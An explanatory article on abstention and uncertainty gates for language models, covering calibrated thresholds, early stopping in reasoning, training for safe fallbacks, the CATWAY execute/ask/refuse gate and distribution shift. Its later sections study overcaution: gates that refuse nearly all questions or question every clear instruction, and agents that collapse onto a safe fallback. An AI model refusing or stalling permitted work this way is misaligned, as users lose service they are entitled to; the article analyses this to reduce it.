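Guidance is best until q reaches 0.5, the default model is best from there to about 0.67, and abstention is best above that.

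The guided and unguided losses are both 0.225 at q = 0.5. If the abstention loss is lower than this, the default model is never the best choice. With an abstention loss of 0.20, for example, the system should use the guide until q reaches about 0.43 and then abstain. If the abstention loss is above 0.30, the system should never abstain, because the default model's loss is at most 0.30.

The default model is useful in this example because unfamiliar inputs increase its loss less than they increase the guided model's. If they increased both losses by 0.35, the default model's loss would always be 0.10 higher than the guided model's, and the system should switch directly from guidance to abstention at q = 0.57.

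These thresholds apply to a probability, so developers can't compare them directly with a Mahalanobis distance or an ensemble's variance. They can instead use a calibration set to estimate the guided and unguided losses at each level of the uncertainty score.

### Limiting errors among accepted answers

Developers may prefer to set a maximum error rate for the answers that the system gives. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, present a method for this called CIC:

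1. Record an uncertainty score for each calibration answer and whether the answer is wrong.
2. For each candidate threshold, find the error rate among the answers it would accept, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the true rate.
3. Use the loosest threshold whose bound is within the chosen limit. If no threshold qualifies, report that the limit is unattainable.

Suppose a threshold accepts 500 calibration answers and 30 of them are wrong, an error rate of 6%. At 95% confidence, a simple upper bound on the true error rate based on Hoeffding's inequality is about 11.5%, while the exact Clopper–Pearson bound is about 8%. If the limit is 10%, developers could use this threshold only with the Clopper–Pearson bound. If they try 20 thresholds, a bad one could pass by luck, so each bound needs a higher confidence level, which raises the Clopper–Pearson bound to about 9.6%.

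Dong and Shinnou prove that, at the chosen confidence level, any threshold the method returns keeps the true error rate within the limit. They state the result for exchangeable data, but the proof assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger condition. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate, so it doesn't limit errors on unfamiliar inputs.

The method was tested on trivia questions, with semantic entropy as the uncertainty score. Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. The table shows results for a 10% limit with the Clopper–Pearson bound, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

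| Model | Errors when answering everything | Errors among accepted answers | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 16.3% | 8.6% | 51.7% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 8.6% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 9.0% | 93.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8.8% | 8.8% | 99.9% |

The weakest models had to leave almost half of the questions unanswered to meet the same limit. With a 5% limit, the method found no threshold for Vicuna 7B in 99 of the 100 splits. It found one in the remaining split, where 5.7% of the accepted test answers were wrong. When so few splits produce a threshold, those that do probably had unusually favourable calibration data.

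The experiments also don't follow the theorem exactly. They try every calibration score as a threshold but don't use the stricter confidence level that trying many thresholds requires. The proof therefore doesn't cover this version, although the results are still mostly within the limits.

### Stopping partway through an answer

A reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens and still give a wrong answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that decides after every token whether to continue. A small network uses the language model's activations to estimate the probability that the final answer will be right. The system stops when this estimate falls below r, the value of abstaining. If handing the problem to a person is worth as much as a 40% chance of a correct answer, r is 0.4.

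To train the small network, Davidov and colleagues let the language model finish many solutions, then label every position in each one by whether the solution's final answer was right. An intermediate mistake that the model later corrects therefore counts as a success.

On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When the system answered only one problem in ten and abstained on the rest, 64% of its answers were right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. Qwen 2.5's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best such method.

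If the estimated probabilities are exact, the rule is never worse on average than always answering, but it can still stop too early. Suppose r is 0.4 and a solution currently has a 30% chance of success. The next step will show that it is either on track, with a 90% chance of success, or hopeless. The probability that it is on track must be one third, since the average is 30%. Stopping now is worth 0.4, but waiting one step and then deciding is worth (1/3 × 0.9) + (2/3 × 0.4), or about 0.57. Davidov and colleagues account for this in their proof, which shows that a fixed stopping point can do better if poor solutions sometimes recover.

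A threshold set on one half of the test data gave an abstention rate on the other half that was, on average, within 1.2 percentage points of the target. This shows that developers can control how often the system abstains on similar data, but it doesn't limit the error rate or show what happens on a new kind of problem. In a separate test, a network trained on easy school mathematics still ranked solutions to the competition problems well.

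Stopping partway through also means that the default model never has to finish an output that the guide began.

### Training a model to choose a safe fallback

Language models already abstain to some extent without a separate gate. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that models given the option to abstain behave as if they compare an internal confidence signal with a threshold. Adding a steering vector for high confidence made Gemma 3 27B abstain less often, and reversing the vector made it abstain more. A vector meant to change something else, such as politeness, might also affect confidence, so developers should compare how often the model abstains with and without steering.

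In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model directly to make this decision. The model earns a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error. Depending on the task, the fallback could be saying "I don't know", undoing changes to a database or handing the task to another model. Maximizing the average reward leads to Chow's rule again, because an attempt earns more on average than the fallback only if its chance of success is above c.

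Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to learn this rule. In one maze, an agent could either look for the goal or go to a safe square that was easy to reach. With c = 0.4, agents trained with two standard methods soon chose the safe square every time. Early in training, attempts to reach the goal usually fail, so the safe square can give more reward on average. The agent then almost never looks for the goal and has hardly any successes to learn from.

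Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, maximizes a different quantity for each task:

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log(1 − P(error))

Suppose c is 0.4 and the model succeeds 1% of the time, makes an error 1% of the time and otherwise falls back. Doubling its success rate to 2% by replacing fallbacks with successes raises the average reward by only 0.006, but it raises the new quantity by 0.42, which gives the model a much stronger incentive to keep trying.

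This formula also favors some attempts that Chow's rule would reject. If an attempt succeeds with a fixed probability s that is below c, the quantity is highest when the model attempts the task with probability (1 − c)/(1 − s). With c = 0.8 and s = 0.1, this probability is about 22%, whereas under Chow's rule the model would never attempt the task. In practice, training may produce a more cautious model, because a batch of attempts without any success does not make the model more likely to attempt the task.

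On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate of Qwen3 4B from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The error rate is a share of all problems, including those the model declined to answer. The model therefore solved at most 20.9% of the problems originally. At the cautious setting it solved at most 17.8%, so at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong.

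The same model can be more or less cautious depending on an instruction in its prompt, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." The training used only mathematics problems, but the more cautious instructions also made the model better at choosing when to abstain on unanswerable questions in other subjects.

A safe fallback can improve success. In Minesweeper, rewarding the model when it avoided mines but didn't finish the board raised its success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that this led the model to safer positions from which it could finish more often. But success improved in only one of the three kinds of task they tried, and the improvement depended on the choice of c, since success fell slightly with c = 0.25.

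### Execute, ask or refuse

Sometimes the best alternative to an answer is a question. *CATWAY* is a gate for robots controlled by language models, and it chooses between carrying out an instruction, asking about it and refusing it. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, starts with a table of losses for four kinds of instruction:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
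| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The gate estimates the probability of each kind of instruction and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. If an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be unsafe, executing it has an expected loss of 2.0, asking 1.1 and refusing 3.6, so the robot should ask. When these are the only two possibilities, it should execute only if the instruction is more than about 95% likely to be clear. An operator who considers unnecessary questions a bigger problem can raise their loss in the table without retraining the gate.

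CATWAY estimates the probabilities by prompting a language model ten times to classify the instruction and once to rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A simple statistical model, fitted to 432 household instructions, combines the answers. Derner tested the gate with three language models, each with and without reasoning.

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions with any of these set-ups. But asking the language model directly whether to execute, ask or refuse led to only one unsafe execution in 852 decisions, so the test doesn't show that CATWAY is safer. CATWAY's average loss on household instructions was lower, at 0.28 compared with 0.83 for the direct question. But it was also more cautious, executing only 72% of the clear household instructions compared with 92%, and it called the language model eleven times per decision instead of once.

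### When the inputs change

A confidence threshold that works on one kind of input can let through too many errors on another. In 2020, Kamath and colleagues showed that a question-answering model's raw confidence can be unreliable when the questions come from a new source. They trained a second model to predict the first one's errors, and it predicted them better when its training data included some questions from another known source.

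Terven and colleagues found a similar problem with a newer model, Qwen3 14B. They calibrated its confidence on TriviaQA questions and accepted answers with an estimated probability of being correct above 65%. If the estimates were right, fewer than 35% of the accepted answers should be wrong. The actual error rate was 23.0% on new TriviaQA questions but 63.2% on NQ-Open, a different collection of factual questions.

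NQ-Open was harder for the model, and the confidence score was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.65 instead of 0.78. Strict grading explains part of the high error rate. A reviewer who checked 75 NQ-Open responses found 19 right answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong.

A better score reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model to judge 8,000 answers as right or wrong. With the same threshold, its error rate was 16.2% on TriviaQA and 45.7% on NQ-Open. By the scoring rule above, never answering would have scored better on NQ-Open.

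Changes in the inputs can also make a gate too cautious. Derner tested a simpler gate that used only the ten classifications. With Gemma 4 without reasoning, all ten classifications were "clear" for 199 household instructions, but 38 of those were not labeled clear. Calibration therefore set the gate to ask a question even when the classifications were unanimous. In two new settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot, all 42 instructions unanimously classified as clear really were clear, but the gate still asked about every one. Its average loss was 0.271, compared with 0.094 for asking the language model directly and 0.028 for the full version of CATWAY.

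Neither threshold could adjust by itself, because both depended on error rates from the original data. A separate check for unfamiliar inputs could show that those rates may no longer apply. Developers would still need labelled examples of the new inputs to find out whether either threshold was too loose or too strict.

### The cost of refusing too often

A system can have a selective risk of zero and be almost useless because it refuses nearly every question. When Terven and colleagues raised the confidence threshold to 85%, their original filter answered only two of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, both correctly. At the same threshold, the trained judge answered 20.9% of the questions and got 11.3% of those answers wrong. A better uncertainty score can therefore reduce unnecessary refusals without lowering the threshold.

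The loss from abstaining also depends on how many cases the people who take over can handle. Suppose a system receives 1,000 cases a day and hands 10% to staff who can review only 60 a day. The queue grows by 40 cases a day, so each new abstention waits longer. In the three-way example, if the delay raises the loss from abstaining from 0.25 to above 0.30, the default model becomes the better choice for even the most unfamiliar inputs.

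Refusals may also be more common for some groups of users than for others, and Davidov and colleagues warn that such differences could lead to unequal service. An uncertainty gate could easily have this effect, because it is more likely to treat inputs as unfamiliar when they come from people whose language, accent or medical condition is rare in the training data. Developers should therefore measure coverage for each group as well as overall.

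### What should users be told?

Davidov and colleagues also warn that users may come to assume that a system always abstains when it is uncertain. A silent fallback would make this assumption more dangerous. In the three-way example, the expected loss is 0.12 for a guided output at q = 0.2 and 0.24 for an unguided output at q = 0.6. Users who can't tell which kind they received will trust the unguided output too much or the guided one too little.

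A useful notice would explain which guidance the model did not use and how that affects the result. A doctor using an eye-test forecast could read: "This forecast does not use typical patterns of disease, because this patient's results are unusual. Errors may be larger." A general warning that AI can make mistakes would appear on every forecast, so it wouldn't help the doctor decide which ones to check.

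The gate should trigger the notice, since the language model's own description of its confidence may be a poor guide. Kumaran and colleagues found that the confidence models expressed in words distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. A notice triggered by the gate reliably shows that it has closed, but the gate can still miss an unfamiliar input, so an output without a notice isn't necessarily reliable.

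If the gate reduces the guidance weight gradually, developers also need to decide when to show the notice. They could show it once the expected loss is high enough to change what a user should do, such as whether to order another test. The system can log smaller changes for its operators. If attackers might try to force the fallback, detailed scores should also go in the log instead of being shown to users, because they would help an attacker find inputs that close the gate.
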